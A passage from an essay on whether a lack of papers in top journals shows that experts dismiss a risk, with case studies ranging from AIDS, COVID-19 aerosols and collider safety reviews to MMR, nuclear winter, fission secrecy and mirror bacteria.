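Keynyn Brysse and colleagues named this tendency in *Climate change prediction: Erring on the side of least drama?* (2013). They compared earlier projections with what happened and found that scientists had underestimated several effects of warming more often than they had exaggerated them. Brysse and colleagues attribute this to values such as restraint and moderation, which make a dramatic result seem to need more support than a dull one.

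But an underestimate does not show that scientists privately expected worse. Specialists in the early 1980s believed that the ozone layer would thin slowly. A model may also give too low a result because it leaves out a poorly understood process, such as how ice sheets break up, even if no one is downplaying the risk.

*Betting on the best case* (2021), by Florian Jehn and colleagues, compared how often reports by the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change, the UN's climate science body, mention different amounts of warming with how likely each amount was. Warming of 3°C or more received less attention than its probability warranted. One plausible reason is that governments had set targets of 1.5 and 2°C in the Paris Agreement and wanted to know what meeting them would achieve. Researchers can respond to that demand without thinking that higher warming is unlikely or harmless.

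A related dispute took place in a top journal in 2022. A widely discussed article in the *Proceedings of the National Academy of Sciences* called for more research on catastrophic warming, and Matthew Burgess, Roger Pielke Jr. and Justin Ritchie replied in the same journal that climate research already relied too heavily on implausibly high emissions scenarios. Both sides may be right about what they measured, because many studies can use an extreme emissions scenario while few examine what a world 4°C warmer would be like to live in. Whether researchers neglect the worst outcomes therefore depends on which kind of study is counted.

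### AIDS and the four-month wait

AIDS is the clearest case of a journal delaying a warning. In January 1981 Michael Gottlieb, an immunologist at the University of California, Los Angeles, saw a 31-year-old man with a rare pneumonia and almost none of the white blood cells that coordinate the immune response. Gottlieb told the magazine POZ that colleagues then referred three more patients whose cases were practically identical. Dartmouth Medicine's *The Anatomy of an Epidemic* reports that by May, Gottlieb and his colleague Andrew Saxon were sure they were seeing an epidemic.

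The doctors hoped to publish quickly in the *New England Journal of Medicine*, but its editors would not speed up their review and could not promise to accept the paper. AIDS Monument's *CDC Reports Initial Cases of HIV/AIDS in Los Angeles* puts the expected wait at four months or more. The doctors could not go to the newspapers in the meantime, because the journal would then have dropped the paper.

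This policy dated from 1969, when the journal's editor, Franz Ingelfinger, announced that he would reject any manuscript that had already appeared elsewhere. Many other medical journals copied it. *The Ingelfinger rule, embargoes, and journal peer review* (Altman, 1996) describes the long controversy that followed. Critics said the rule restricted the flow of information, while its defenders said findings released before peer review might be inaccurate.

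The doctors got around this by sending a short report to the *Morbidity and Mortality Weekly Report*, a bulletin of the Centers for Disease Control (CDC), the US public health agency, which did not endanger their chances with the journal. The report, by Gottlieb, Schanker and colleagues, appeared on 5 June 1981 and described five cases. Curran and Jaffe (2011, in *AIDS*), who both worked on the CDC's response, write that the first peer-reviewed article, on a rare cancer in similar patients, followed in *The Lancet* about four months later. The *New England Journal of Medicine* published the longer version of Gottlieb's report on 10 December.

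An outsider who searched the leading medical journals in August 1981 would have found nothing on the new disease later named AIDS, although about thirty CDC officers and staff were already investigating it. Experts believed the disease was dangerous and had written about it, and a top journal would later publish their work.

Anthony Fauci, who later led the US government's infectious disease institute, recalls in *Dr. Anthony Fauci Shares Insights on His Career and Leadership* that he at first took the June report for a fluke and suspected a drug that suppressed the immune system. This was a reasonable guess, since all five patients had used inhalant drugs. He changed his mind in July, when a second bulletin reported 26 cases from several cities. A referee who saw only the first five cases might fairly have asked for more evidence.

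The bulletin also helped to produce that evidence. In CDC's *Defining Moments in MMWR History* (2017), Harold Jaffe remembers doctors calling to say that they had seen a similar case but hadn't known what it was. A doctor who had seen one unusual case had no reason to write a paper until somebody else did. An absence of papers can therefore delay new ones, because the first publication allows other people to recognise what they have seen.

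Experts took longer to agree that AIDS was infectious. In 1982 investigators interviewed 13 of the first 19 patients reported in and around Los Angeles and found that nine had had sexual contact with another patient. They then linked 40 of 90 patients across ten cities. Curran and Jaffe write that many scientists still doubted an infectious cause, because they had rival theories or were in denial. Cases among people with haemophilia, recipients of blood transfusions and infants greatly strengthened the evidence. A French team described the virus in May 1983, and an American team provided further proof in 1984.

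The journals' delay was short compared with the time the virus had already spread undetected. Jaffe and his colleagues later tested stored blood from a group of about 7,000 gay men in San Francisco, and estimated that 30% of them were already infected when the group's first few cases of AIDS were found in 1981. On the same basis, 200,000 to 300,000 gay men may have been infected nationwide. People can carry the virus for years without symptoms, so doctors had little to report until the epidemic was well established.

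### Warnings before COVID-19 and doubts during it

The SARS outbreak of 2002 and 2003 killed hundreds of people, so the risk of a coronavirus pandemic was hardly speculative by 2020. A 2007 review in *Clinical Microbiology Reviews* called the large reservoir of SARS-like viruses in bats, combined with the eating of exotic mammals, a "time bomb". In 2013 researchers reported in *Nature* that they had isolated a live bat virus that could enter human cells by the same route as the SARS virus. The title of a 2015 paper in *Nature Medicine* said that such viruses showed "potential for human emergence".

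Public health officials agreed, and in December 2015 the World Health Organization (WHO) included SARS and a related disease, MERS, in its first list of priority diseases for urgent research. Anyone who read leading journals before the pandemic could have learned that experts took the threat seriously. Governments were still poorly prepared for COVID-19, so the delay was in policy rather than publication.

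The dispute over how COVID-19 spreads fits the complaint about slow experts better. In March 2020 the WHO told the public on social media that the disease was not airborne. It said the disease spread mainly through contaminated surfaces and large droplets, which fall to the ground within a metre or two. Many scientists who study aerosols, much finer particles that can float around a room, thought this was wrong. If they were right, ventilation and good masks mattered more than cleaning surfaces.

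In May 2020, *Science* published an article that took the aerosol scientists' side. In July, Lidia Morawska and Donald Milton, backed by many other scientists, appealed to doctors and health authorities in *It Is Time to Address Airborne Transmission of COVID-19*, a commentary in *Clinical Infectious Diseases*. The WHO did not plainly acknowledge in its public guidance until 2021 that the virus could spread through aerosols that stay suspended in poorly ventilated rooms.

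*What were the historical reasons for the resistance to recognizing airborne transmission during the COVID-19 pandemic?* (Jose-Luis Jimenez and colleagues, 2022) traces that resistance to the early twentieth century. In 1910 the American health official Charles Chapin argued that most infections spread by contact or droplets. He was partly reacting to the old belief that bad air caused disease. People usually catch such infections at close range, and his successors took this as proof that droplets were responsible. But aerosols are also most concentrated near the person who breathes them out, so infection at close range fits both explanations.

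Several of these historians, including Jimenez and Morawska, had taken part in the dispute, and their side won. The published record supports their account of the timing, though. The case for airborne spread appeared in a top journal within months, while the infection control specialists who advised health authorities remained unconvinced. A physicist and a hospital doctor would have given different answers about what "the experts" believed, and readers could not tell from an article in *Science* which group was advising the government.

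### Choosing cases in hindsight

These hazards are all famous because they turned out to be real, so they cannot show how often the hazards that journals ignore prove real. Suppose scientists propose 100 hazards, five prove real, and top journals publish nothing on any of the 100 for ten years. A historian who studies only the five would find that the journals were late every time, but anyone who had dismissed all 100 would have been right about 95 of them. The journals' silence would not have helped anyone tell the real hazards from the imaginary ones, because it was the same for both.

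Hindsight also affects what counts as a warning. In 1984, Chubachi's low ozone readings came from one odd year at one station, though they now look like a missed warning. Historians remember the odd readings that led to a discovery, not the many that led nowhere.

A better test starts from a list of possible hazards drawn up before the outcome was known. *The Matthew effect in environmental science publication* (Grandjean, Eriksen and colleagues, 2011) came close to this. In 2006 the US Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) had named 13 chemicals, all produced in large amounts, for which it urgently needed data on hazards and exposure. Grandjean and colleagues searched 119,636 articles published in 78 environmental science journals between 2000 and 2009, and counted the links between articles and chemicals in a database.

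| Chemical | Links to articles, 2000–2009 |
|---|---|
| Copper | 9,573 |
| Lead | 8,926 |
| Mercury | 4,399 |
| All 13 EPA priority chemicals together | 352 |

One chemical, 1,3-dichlorobenzene, accounted for 242 of the 352 links, and at least four of the 13 chemicals had none. The EPA's request made little difference, as the 13 chemicals together averaged 36 links a year from 2000 to 2006 and 39 a year from 2007 to 2009. People have known since antiquity that lead is poisonous, but researchers still published hundreds of articles on it every year.

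The "Matthew effect" is the sociologist Robert Merton's name for the tendency of people with recognition to receive more of it. Grandjean and colleagues suggest that well-studied chemicals attract further study in the same way. Laboratories already own instruments that measure metals cheaply and can run hundreds of tests a week. Supervisors who built their careers on metals recommend them to students, who would find research on an obscure chemical slower and less predictable. Specialists in a popular chemical also cite one another.

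Elite journals do not seem to be the main cause. The top third of journals by impact factor supplied 58% of the links to the twenty most studied chemicals and 56% of the links to all chemicals. If prestigious journals had favored familiar substances much more than other journals did, the first figure would have been clearly higher than the second. Similarly, Pestel and Oswald found that economists mostly blamed a lack of time for their absence from climate research.

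The study shows that researchers can leave a possible hazard almost unstudied even after a government agency has publicly asked for research on it. For such a chemical, a lack of papers is very weak evidence that toxicologists think it is safe. The figures do not show that journals missed 13 dangers, because the EPA listed the chemicals for lack of data and some may be harmless. Lead and mercury still poison people, so continued research on them is not necessarily wasted. The study may also have missed some articles on the listed chemicals because the database recorded them under other numbers.

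Kristiansson, Coria and colleagues found a similar concentration in a later and larger search, published as *Does the scientific knowledge reflect the chemical diversity of environmental pollution?* (2021). They looked for 18,928 chemicals in 131,227 papers published between 2000 and 2019 in 15 leading journals on the effects of pollution. Half of all mentions were of 65 chemicals, and about four fifths of the chemicals never appeared in the titles, abstracts or keywords.

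They also found that attention can shift considerably within twenty years. No paper from 2000 mentioned the painkiller diclofenac. The journals began to cover it after researchers discovered that it was the main cause of a collapse in Pakistan's vulture populations, and by 2019 it was among the most frequently mentioned chemicals.

By contrast, the insecticide lindane's share of mentions fell from 1.5% in 2000 to 0.05% in 2019. An international treaty had banned it as a persistent pollutant in 2009, and Kristiansson and colleagues suggest that researchers turned to chemicals that were still in use. Governments had acted on experts' concern about lindane, so the shortage of recent papers was not a sign that the concern had gone away.

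## What do journals print when experts reject a risk?

Experts who reject a danger sometimes publish their reasons. An observer can learn from these rebuttals that researchers examined the danger and dismissed it, which can't be inferred from a lack of risk papers.

Suppose a field that disbelieves in a risk has a 50% chance of publishing a rebuttal, and a field that believes in it has a 10% chance, because a few members may dissent. In the first invented example above, the chance of finding no risk papers was 0.61 if experts believe in the risk and 0.95 if they disbelieve. If rebuttals and risk papers appear independently, an observer who starts with a 50% chance that experts believe should lower it to 11% after finding rebuttals but no risk papers, and raise it to 54% after finding neither. The estimate barely moves in the second case because the missing rebuttals, which are evidence against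 considered disbelief, roughly offset the missing risk papers. Both may be missing because few people in the field have considered the risk.

The result depends on how often disbelief leads to published rebuttals, and this varies a great deal.

### Could a particle accelerator destroy the Earth?

In 1974 the physicists Tsung-Dao Lee and Gian-Carlo Wick suggested in *Physical Review D* that very dense nuclear matter might take an abnormal form, perhaps more stable than the ordinary kind. At a conference that year someone asked what would happen if this abnormal matter could grow by absorbing its surroundings. Lawrence Berkeley Laboratory had an accelerator, the Bevalac, that might produce such matter. *Accelerator Disaster Scenarios, the Unabomber, and Scientific Risks* (Kapusta, 2008) describes how the laboratory gathered a committee, including Lee, in January 1978. After a day and a half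 the members agreed unanimously that there was no danger, partly because cosmic rays, fast particles from space, had struck the moon at similar energies for billions of years without destroying it.

The committee explained its reasoning in a one-page document, dated May 1979, that few physicists saw. When Kapusta later asked the laboratory director's office for a copy, the office had no record of one. Anyone who searched the journals in the 1980s could have found Lee and Wick's speculation but not the committee's answer to the fear that speculation had raised.

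Twenty years later, physicists faced a similar question in public. In July 1999, shortly before the Relativistic Heavy Ion Collider (RHIC) opened at Brookhaven National Laboratory, *Scientific American* printed a reader's letter asking whether it could create a black hole. The physicist Frank Wilczek replied that it could not. He added that it might produce "strangelets", hypothetical lumps of matter containing strange quarks, though he thought a disaster implausible. Newspapers covered the story, and Brookhaven's director asked Wilczek and three other physicists for a report. Their *Review of Speculative "Disaster Scenarios" at RHIC*, which again relied partly on the moon's survival, found the proposed mechanisms "firmly excluded" and later appeared in *Reviews of Modern Physics*.

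Three theorists at CERN, the European particle physics laboratory, reached the same verdict in *Will relativistic heavy-ion colliders destroy our planet?*, published in *Physics Letters B*. They wrote that RHIC could run safely for 500 million years. If that means an annual risk of up to one in 500 million, it still allows 12 expected deaths a year in a population of six billion. The Cambridge physicist Adrian Kent criticized such reassurances in *A critical look at risk assessments for global catastrophes*, but noted that physicists generally found the theoretical arguments against dangerous strangelets convincing. Critics could examine these papers in a way that Berkeley's single page would not have allowed.

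CERN's Large Hadron Collider (LHC) raised the question of black holes again. In 2001, physicists calculated that it might make one every second if space has extra dimensions (Johnson 2009, *The Black Hole Case*). A 2003 CERN safety study concluded that these black holes would evaporate at once through Hawking radiation. But nobody had observed this radiation, and a 2004 paper in *Physical Review D* called its existence an open question. CERN therefore needed a safety argument that held even if black holes were stable.

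*Review of the Safety of LHC Collisions* (2008), CERN's new safety review by Ellis, Giudice and colleagues, began with cosmic rays. Since the Earth formed, more than 3 × 10²² cosmic rays with at least the energy of an LHC collision have struck it, the equivalent of about 100,000 complete LHC programmes. But cosmic rays hit a stationary target, so anything they create moves very fast and might pass straight through the Earth. Some of what the LHC creates could be slow enough to stay, because its beams collide head-on. Electrically charged black holes would stop inside the Earth in either case, but neutral ones might not.

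In *Astrophysical implications of hypothetical stable TeV-scale black holes*, Giddings and Mangano (2008) assessed the risk from neutral black holes by looking at white dwarfs and neutron stars, which are dense enough to stop them. In theories with extra dimensions, gravity is unusually strong below a certain crossover distance and normal beyond it. If this distance is below about 200 ångströms (20 millionths of a millimetre), a black hole trapped in the Earth would grow too slowly to matter within the solar system's lifetime. If it is above about 15 ångströms, black holes made by cosmic rays would already have destroyed dense stars that astronomers know to be at least a billion years old. The two ranges overlap, so no dangerous case remains. Giddings and Mangano assumed the fastest possible growth in the Earth and the slowest possible growth in the stars.

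"Astrophysical implications of hypothetical stable TeV-scale black holes" appeared in *Physical Review D* in 2008. It concluded that such black holes pose no significant risk, but someone searching carelessly could count it as a warning, because much of it calculates how a black hole would consume the planet.

Johnson, a law professor, is suspicious of these rebuttals because laboratories commissioned them in response to media attention, and because physicists quietly dropped earlier arguments when flaws emerged. Particle physicists also had reason to fear losing their machines, since the US Congress had cancelled a larger collider in 1993. Rebuttals from people with so much at stake are weaker evidence that experts sincerely reject the risk. But Kapusta knew of no professional physicist who was truly worried, and other specialists can check the argument from dense stars whatever the motives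 behind it.

### A warning in *The Lancet*

In February 1998, *The Lancet* published a report by Andrew Wakefield and colleagues on 12 children with developmental disorders and bowel problems. The report suggested a link to the combined measles, mumps and rubella (MMR) vaccine. *Vaccine Safety*, a later review, points out that the report made no real comparison between vaccinated and unvaccinated children. The suspicion rested on timing, but signs of autism tend to appear at about the age when children receive the vaccine anyway.

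The same issue carried a sceptical commentary, and health agencies continued to recommend the vaccine. Larger studies soon followed. That May, *The Lancet* published a 14-year Finnish study that found no evidence of a link. In 1999 it published an analysis of 498 autistic children in and around London that found no sudden rise in cases after Britain introduced the vaccine in 1988. In 2002 the *New England Journal of Medicine* published a study of 537,303 Danish children, in which those who had received the vaccine were no more likely to develop autism than those who had not.

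Ten of Wakefield's co-authors withdrew their support for the paper's interpretation in 2004, and *The Lancet* retracted the paper in 2010. The paper turned out to be dishonest as well as weak. *The contribution of environmental exposure to the etiology of autism spectrum disorder* reports that three of the 12 children in the study had no diagnosis of autism, and that a lawyer planning to sue vaccine manufacturers had paid Wakefield.

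A risk paper in a top journal was therefore a poor guide to expert belief. The later rebuttals could also mislead an observer. Hornig, Briese and colleagues (2008) were still testing the idea in *Lack of Association between Measles Virus Vaccine and Autism with Enteropathy*, ten years after the original report and four years after a major American review rejected it. The steady flow of such papers was more likely due to continuing public fear than to uncertainty among experts.

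### The dispute over nuclear winter

Experts have neither accepted nor rejected the more extreme predictions of nuclear winter. According to the theory, soot from cities burning after a nuclear war would rise high into the atmosphere, block sunlight and cool the ground. In December 1983, *Science* published calculations by Richard Turco, Carl Sagan and three colleagues, who found that a war involving several thousand megatons of explosives could lower land temperatures to between −15 and −25°C.

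Their model treated the atmosphere as a single column of air, so it could not represent winds or the warming influence of the oceans. Other researchers soon published three-dimensional simulations, including one in *Nature* in 1984. Starley Thompson and Stephen Schneider, who co-wrote it, argued in *Foreign Affairs* in 1986 that the cooling would be much milder than first predicted. Schneider had previously corrected his own 1971 overestimate of the cooling effect of industrial particles. Turco, Sagan and their colleagues returned to *Science* in 1990 with a lower estimate, in which summer temperatures on land still fell by an average of 10 to 20°C across the northern mid-latitudes.

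Modern climate models have not ended the argument. In 2018 a team from Los Alamos, an American nuclear weapons laboratory, simulated a limited regional war and found significant global cooling highly unlikely. A year later, the same journal published a simulation by Joshua Coupe and colleagues of a war between the United States and Russia, which found freezing summers over much of the northern hemisphere. The two papers don't directly contradict each other, because they describe very different wars. Coupe's team also assumed 150 million tonnes of soot, whereas the Los Alamos team modelled the fires to estimate how much soot would rise.

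Much of the dispute concerns the soot. The National Academies' *Potential Environmental Effects of Nuclear War* (2025), requested by the US Congress, finds relatively large uncertainties about fires, emissions and how societies would respond. These uncertainties accumulate along the chain from explosion to famine. Exchange Monitor's *NNSA and National Academies roll out study on enviro effects* adds that the committee wanted researchers to study the range of possible outcomes rather than concentrate on extreme cases. *How Would Nuclear War Affect Climate?* (Ross, 2025) describes scientists as divided.

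An observer can see this division in the journals, which contain warnings, challenges and revised estimates. The 1983 paper also shows that *Science* would publish work on a speculative, civilisation-scale risk, at least when it included a physical model. This counts against the idea that top journals have always excluded such subjects by policy.

### When do experts bother to reply?

The Berkeley committee and the RHIC review reached the same conclusion, partly by the same argument. The committee wrote a page that the laboratory lost, while the RHIC review was published in a leading journal. The most obvious difference between the two cases is that newspapers had reported the fears about RHIC.

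Once the public is alarmed, experts may answer even claims they consider absurd. Johnson mentions a blogger's theory that the liquid helium cooling the LHC's magnets might explode like a small supernova. Two CERN theorists posted a paper in September 2008 explaining why it could not. Without such pressure, physicists often ignore ideas they find unconvincing, so the journals contain little record of their disbelief. Leonard Susskind of Stanford wrote that papers denying black hole evaporation "quickly disappear into the infinite junk heap of fringe ideas".

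Experts also have more reason to reply when a false alarm can do harm. Parents who refused the MMR vaccine left children exposed to measles, and a court order could have halted a collider that had cost billions of dollars. Replying is easier when researchers can test the claim with data they already have, as they could with Danish health records for the vaccine and the ages of stars for the collider. Such data may not exist for a technology that hasn't been built.

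Journals sometimes publish papers on a risk that experts reject even when the public isn't alarmed. In 1983, long before the public worried about RHIC, *Nature* published a paper by Piet Hut and Martin Rees on whether an accelerator could trigger a collapse of the vacuum, which would destroy the universe as we know it. They were reassured because cosmic rays had already collided at higher energies without triggering one. In *Possibility of hypothetical stable micro black hole production at future 100 TeV collider*, Sokolov and Pshirkov (2016) repeated the LHC safety analysis for a more powerful machine that nobody had built. In both cases the question led to interesting physics, so the papers contained more than the conclusion that there was little to fear.

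Experts may publish no rebuttals to an obscure risk they think is silly. Editors who consider a topic outside their journal's scope will probably reject rebuttals as well as warnings, so a single policy can explain the absence of both. AI risk is now too well known for obscurity to explain a lack of replies, and critics have published some.

### Eighty-eight alleged false alarms

An observer might hope to skip these difficulties and simply ask how often alarms prove false. Hansen and Tickner, in *The precautionary principle and false alarms*, a chapter in a 2013 report for the European Environment Agency, examined 88 cases that other writers had presented as needless regulation. They counted a case as a regulatory false alarm only if authorities had acted against a suspected risk and later evidence gave at least "high confidence" (67% or more) that the risk was not real. Their list of cases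 gives these totals:

| Hansen and Tickner's verdict | Cases |
|---|---|
| Evidence still uncertain or disputed | 32 |
| Real risk | 28 |
| Alarm that led to no regulation | 11 |
| Critics had considered only part of the risk | 7 |
| Reducing one risk could increase another | 6 |
| Regulatory false alarm | 4 |

The four false alarms concerned the sweetener saccharin, food irradiation, a maize disease and the swine flu of 1976. The United States vaccinated 40 million people against the flu, but the expected epidemic never came. Hansen and Tickner conclude that false alarms are rare compared with warnings that governments wrongly ignored.

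The count of four depends heavily on their definition, which excludes the MMR scare because no authority restricted the vaccine. Four in 88 is about 5%, but the share rises to one in eight if only the cases they judged real or false are counted. Some of the 32 uncertain cases may also yet prove false. Cox (2007), in *Regulatory False Positives*, objects that the original study labelled many uncertain risks "real" on questionable grounds, such as treating deliberately cautious regulatory assumptions as true values. Hansen and Tickner accept that other researchers might classify some cases differently.

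Another problem is that the 88 cases are not a random sample of all the warnings scientists have ever made. Every case was on the list because someone had called it a false alarm, and most came from just four publications. This should have made false alarms more common on the list than among regulated risks in general, so finding only four false alarms is striking if the verdicts are sound.

A different list of warnings gives a very different result. Resources' *True Warnings and False Alarms* reviews a book by Allan Mazur of Syracuse University, who studied 31 public controversies over health and technology from 1948 to 1971. He judged 18 of the warnings valid and 13 mistaken, a false alarm rate of 42%. Warnings from ordinary research at recognised scientific institutions were true more often than those from government agents or campaigners. The amount of news coverage a warning received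 was unrelated to whether it was true.

Either figure might serve as a rough starting point for judging a new scare about a chemical or a food additive. They are of little use for judging a speculative risk, because researchers could eventually check most of the listed hazards against actual harm. The lists also don't record what experts believed at the time, and in the swine flu case most of the government's vaccine advisers had supported mass vaccination. Because every listed case had already attracted public attention, the lists can't be used to estimate how often experts are right when they quietly dismiss a danger.

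## When do experts keep a risk out of print on purpose?

Experts may keep a risk out of print because they take it so seriously that they consider writing about it too dangerous. The philosopher Nick Bostrom coined the term *information hazard* for a harm that could come from spreading true information, such as instructions for making a weapon. If researchers withhold papers for this reason, it reverses the usual argument from silence, which takes missing papers as a sign that experts dismiss the danger. Papers are then more likely to be missing if experts believe in the danger than if they don't, so the likelihood ratio is above 1, and an observer who finds no papers should become more inclined to think that experts are worried.

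The best-documented example is nuclear fission, which physicists discovered just before the Second World War.

### Szilard's campaign for silence

In 1933 the Hungarian physicist Leo Szilard, who had fled the Nazis, thought of a way to release the energy in atomic nuclei. If a neutron striking a nucleus freed two neutrons, each could strike another nucleus, creating a chain reaction. *Scientists with a secret* (Weart, 1976) describes how Szilard soon urged British physicists to share dangerous results only with laboratories in a few countries. They disliked secrecy in science and thought his chain reaction was unworkable, which was true of the mechanisms he then had in mind.

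News that neutrons could split uranium reached New York in January 1939. Szilard asked Enrico Fermi, the leading nuclear physicist at Columbia University, to keep work on fission secret. Fermi answered, "Nuts!" Szilard later recalled that they both wanted to be conservative, but Fermi took this to mean playing down the possibility of a chain reaction, while Szilard took it to mean assuming that one would happen and taking precautions. Fermi's attitude resembles the scientific reticence that Hansen complained about in research on ice sheets.

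On 2 February Szilard wrote to Frédéric Joliot, whose team in Paris was also studying fission. He warned that a chain reaction might lead to extremely dangerous bombs, and said he would cable if American physicists agreed to stop publishing. Fermi wrote to Joliot two days later without mentioning secrecy. No cable came, and in March Joliot's team reported in *Nature* that fission released neutrons.

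The Columbia physicists had found the same thing. They estimated that each fission released about two neutrons, which made a chain reaction seem barely possible. As they finished writing up the results, German troops invaded what remained of Czechoslovakia. Szilard and Edward Teller, another Hungarian refugee, pressed for secrecy. Fermi disliked the idea but agreed to follow the majority and asked the *Physical Review* to delay the papers.

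At the end of March, Szilard and Victor Weisskopf cabled a plan to Paris. Authors would still send their papers to journals, to establish who had discovered what first, but the journals would not print them until everyone was sure they could do no harm. Laboratories in the United States, Britain, France and Denmark would exchange manuscripts privately. Two prominent British physicists promised their support. Niels Bohr went along with the plan, although he doubted that fission could cause a devastating explosion or that physicists could keep important results from military experts.

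Joliot refused because he believed in scientific openness and thought a bomb was many years away, if it was possible at all. He also needed credit for his team's discoveries to raise money for research on nuclear power. The French doubted that every laboratory would keep such an unusual pact, especially one that seemed to come from two refugees with only loose ties to Columbia. A mistaken news report had also led them to think that Americans had already published the main result. In April they estimated in *Nature* that each fission released three to four neutrons. Physicists in Britain and Germany then alerted their governments, and the Columbia group published too.

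In 1939, the physicists most worried about an atomic bomb wanted to keep their results out of print, while those who most wanted to publish thought a bomb was remote. Anyone who judged expert opinion by the journals would have learned mainly what the less worried physicists were doing.

### Breit's committee

In February 1940 Szilard sent the *Physical Review* a paper arguing that a nuclear reactor would probably work, and asked the journal not to print it. Fermi and his student Herbert Anderson then found that carbon absorbs very few neutrons, which made it suitable for a reactor. Fermi lost his temper when Szilard suggested withholding this result, but a senior colleague persuaded him to withhold it. Weart thinks that publication might have changed the course of the war. German physicists wrongly concluded that carbon absorbed too many neutrons, and turned to a rare form of hydrogen but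 never obtained enough of it.

In June 1940 the *Physical Review* published a paper on the first step towards making plutonium. Its authors hadn't noticed the connection with fission. Other physicists, including some from Britain, protested. By then Gregory Breit of the University of Wisconsin had proposed that American journals send sensitive papers to a committee before publication. Henry Smyth, in the official history *Atomic Energy for Military Purposes* (1945), dates this proposal to April 1940, though Weart places it around the beginning of June.

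The editors agreed voluntarily. Breit told them he expected to publish the withheld papers eventually, with their original dates, so authors would not lose credit for their discoveries. Within a few weeks his committee controlled what American journals printed about fission, and it approved only papers it considered harmless. According to Smyth, the committee later had little to do, because most American physicists had moved to war work and few were sending papers to journals.

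### What Flerov noticed

The Soviet physicist Georgy Flerov was well placed to notice the missing papers. In 1940 he and Konstantin Petrzhak had discovered that uranium nuclei sometimes split without being struck by a neutron. According to the bookseller Ptak, their paper was important but drew no comment in the West.

Flerov was an air force lieutenant in 1942 when he came across recent foreign journals in the university library at Voronezh. Scientific Russia reports that he found no articles on nuclear questions, and nothing new by the people who used to write them. He concluded that other countries were secretly working on a bomb.

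Flerov's inference worked because fission had recently been one of the busiest subjects in physics, so a complete lack of papers was surprising. If the leading authors had lost interest in fission, they would probably have published on something else. Boris Dyakov's 2013 history of the Ioffe Institute's part in the Soviet atomic project says that open papers on uranium disappeared in the middle of 1940. That was well over a year before the United States entered the war, so American mobilisation alone doesn't easily explain it.

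But physicists who moved to radar would also have stopped publishing. Suppose Flerov had initially given a secret bomb project a 10% chance, and that such a project had a 90% chance of stopping publication. His estimate should have risen to 67% if other war work had only a 5% chance of doing the same, but only to 17% if that chance was 50%. These numbers are invented, but they show how much the inference depended on ruling out an ordinary explanation.

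Flerov also wanted support for a view he already held. In December 1941 he had urged physicists in Kazan to resume the nuclear research that the German invasion had interrupted. He then wrote to his former supervisor Igor Kurchatov, to the government's science representative Sergei Kaftanov and, in April 1942, to Stalin. The National Museum of Nuclear Science & History's *Georgy Flerov* quotes his warning to Stalin that once the West had a bomb, "there will be no time to decide who was guilty" of abandoning the Soviet work. Such quotations need some care because distorted versions of his letters have been published.

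The museum's biography says it is unclear whether Stalin ever saw the letter, which popular accounts credit with starting the Soviet bomb project. Linda Hall Library's *Georgy Flyorov* (2026), for example, says that Stalin "promptly" set up the project. Dyakov writes that nobody knows what happened to the originals, although one letter did reach Kaftanov. *Flerov, Georgii Nikolaevich* says that Kaftanov later recalled the letters as one of the essential reasons for the government's decision.

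Soviet intelligence already had much better evidence. In July 1941 a British committee had reported that a bomb was feasible, and a spy got the report to Moscow by October, six months before Flerov wrote to Stalin. David Holloway, a historian of the Soviet bomb, says in *David Holloway's Interview* (National Museum of Nuclear Science & History, 2018) that Moscow did nothing with the report. The German army was approaching, and Lavrentiy Beria, the head of the secret police, suspected disinformation. Stalin ordered a small research project on 28 September 1942, after further intelligence about German work. The physicist Rudolf Peierls, reviewing Holloway's book in The New York Review of Books in 1995, thought it unclear whether Flerov's letter would have made a difference by itself.

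Kurchatov, who led the Soviet atomic bomb project, could not tell his colleagues about the stolen reports. He instead suggested promising lines of research at meetings and seminars (Carnegie Corporation of New York, 1995), so they could see what he believed but not his best evidence for it.

In 1941, Yakov Zeldovich and Yulii Khariton sent a Soviet journal their calculation that a bomb would need only about 10 kilograms of uranium. The war prevented its publication, and it did not appear until 1983. Holloway says that they had relied on a paper by Peierls, who had wondered whether he should publish it. His doubts were reasonable, since the paper helped Soviet physicists work out how to make a bomb.

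### Bird flu and mirror life

Biologists have faced similar decisions. In 2011 Ron Fouchier's team in Rotterdam and Yoshihiro Kawaoka's in Wisconsin submitted papers to *Science* and *Nature* on versions of the H5N1 bird flu virus that could spread through the air between ferrets. H5N1 rarely infected people, but it had killed more than half of those known to have caught it. That December a US advisory board on biosecurity recommended that the journals leave out the details others would need to repeat the work.

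The following month, leading flu researchers announced a pause in such experiments, which lasted about a year. In March 2012 the board reviewed revised manuscripts and supported publishing both, voting unanimously for Kawaoka's paper and 12 to 6 for Fouchier's. Both papers had appeared by the end of June.

In early 2012 an observer could not read either paper but could easily learn that experts were worried, because *Nature* and *Science* printed the board's reasons, the announcement of the pause and many commentaries. The dispute was over publishing the instructions, and researchers can often publish a warning without them. This was harder for nuclear physicists in 1939, because the number of neutrons released in fission was both the main evidence of danger and something a bomb-maker needed to know.

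Mirror life is a more speculative risk, since nobody has made any. Many biological molecules could exist in two mirror-image forms, like a pair of hands, but living things mostly use only one. A mirror bacterium would be built from the opposite forms. In December 2024 a group of 38 scientists warned in *Science* that such bacteria might evade the immune systems of people, animals and plants, and spread with few natural enemies. They thought building one would take at least a decade, and recommended that nobody try unless new evidence showed it to be safe.

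Some members of the group, including Kate Adamala of the University of Minnesota, had been working towards mirror cells themselves. Many had doubted the danger at first. The group examined the argument privately with specialists from several fields before going public, and published a technical report of about 300 pages to support the article.

An observer searching leading journals a month earlier would have found papers on making mirror-image molecules but no comparable warning, and might have concluded that biologists were not worried. That was probably true of most biologists, few of whom had considered the question, but those who had studied it most closely were worried. *Wired* had described a possible mirror-cell catastrophe in 2010, so the idea was not secret.

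Flerov's method would not have revealed the warning before it was published, because research on mirror molecules had not stopped and the scientists preparing the warning could continue to publish on other subjects. To outsiders, a group deliberating over a warning looks the same as a group with nothing to say. Even after December 2024, a search limited to research articles would have missed the warning, because *Science* published it as commentary.

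### What companies keep to themselves

Companies may withhold research to protect their profits, whether or not publishing it would be dangerous. In *Science* in 2023, Geoffrey Supran, Stefan Rahmstorf and Naomi Oreskes examined global warming projections that scientists at Exxon, later ExxonMobil, recorded between 1977 and 2003. Depending on the test, 63% to 83% of the projections proved accurate. Meanwhile, the company publicly emphasized how uncertain the science was. ExxonMobil denies that it misled anyone.

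Exxon's scientists also published in peer-reviewed journals, and their findings broadly agreed with those of academic researchers. Outsiders could therefore learn what climate scientists believed from the journals, without seeing the company's internal documents. Those who relied on Exxon's advertisements would have got a much less accurate picture.

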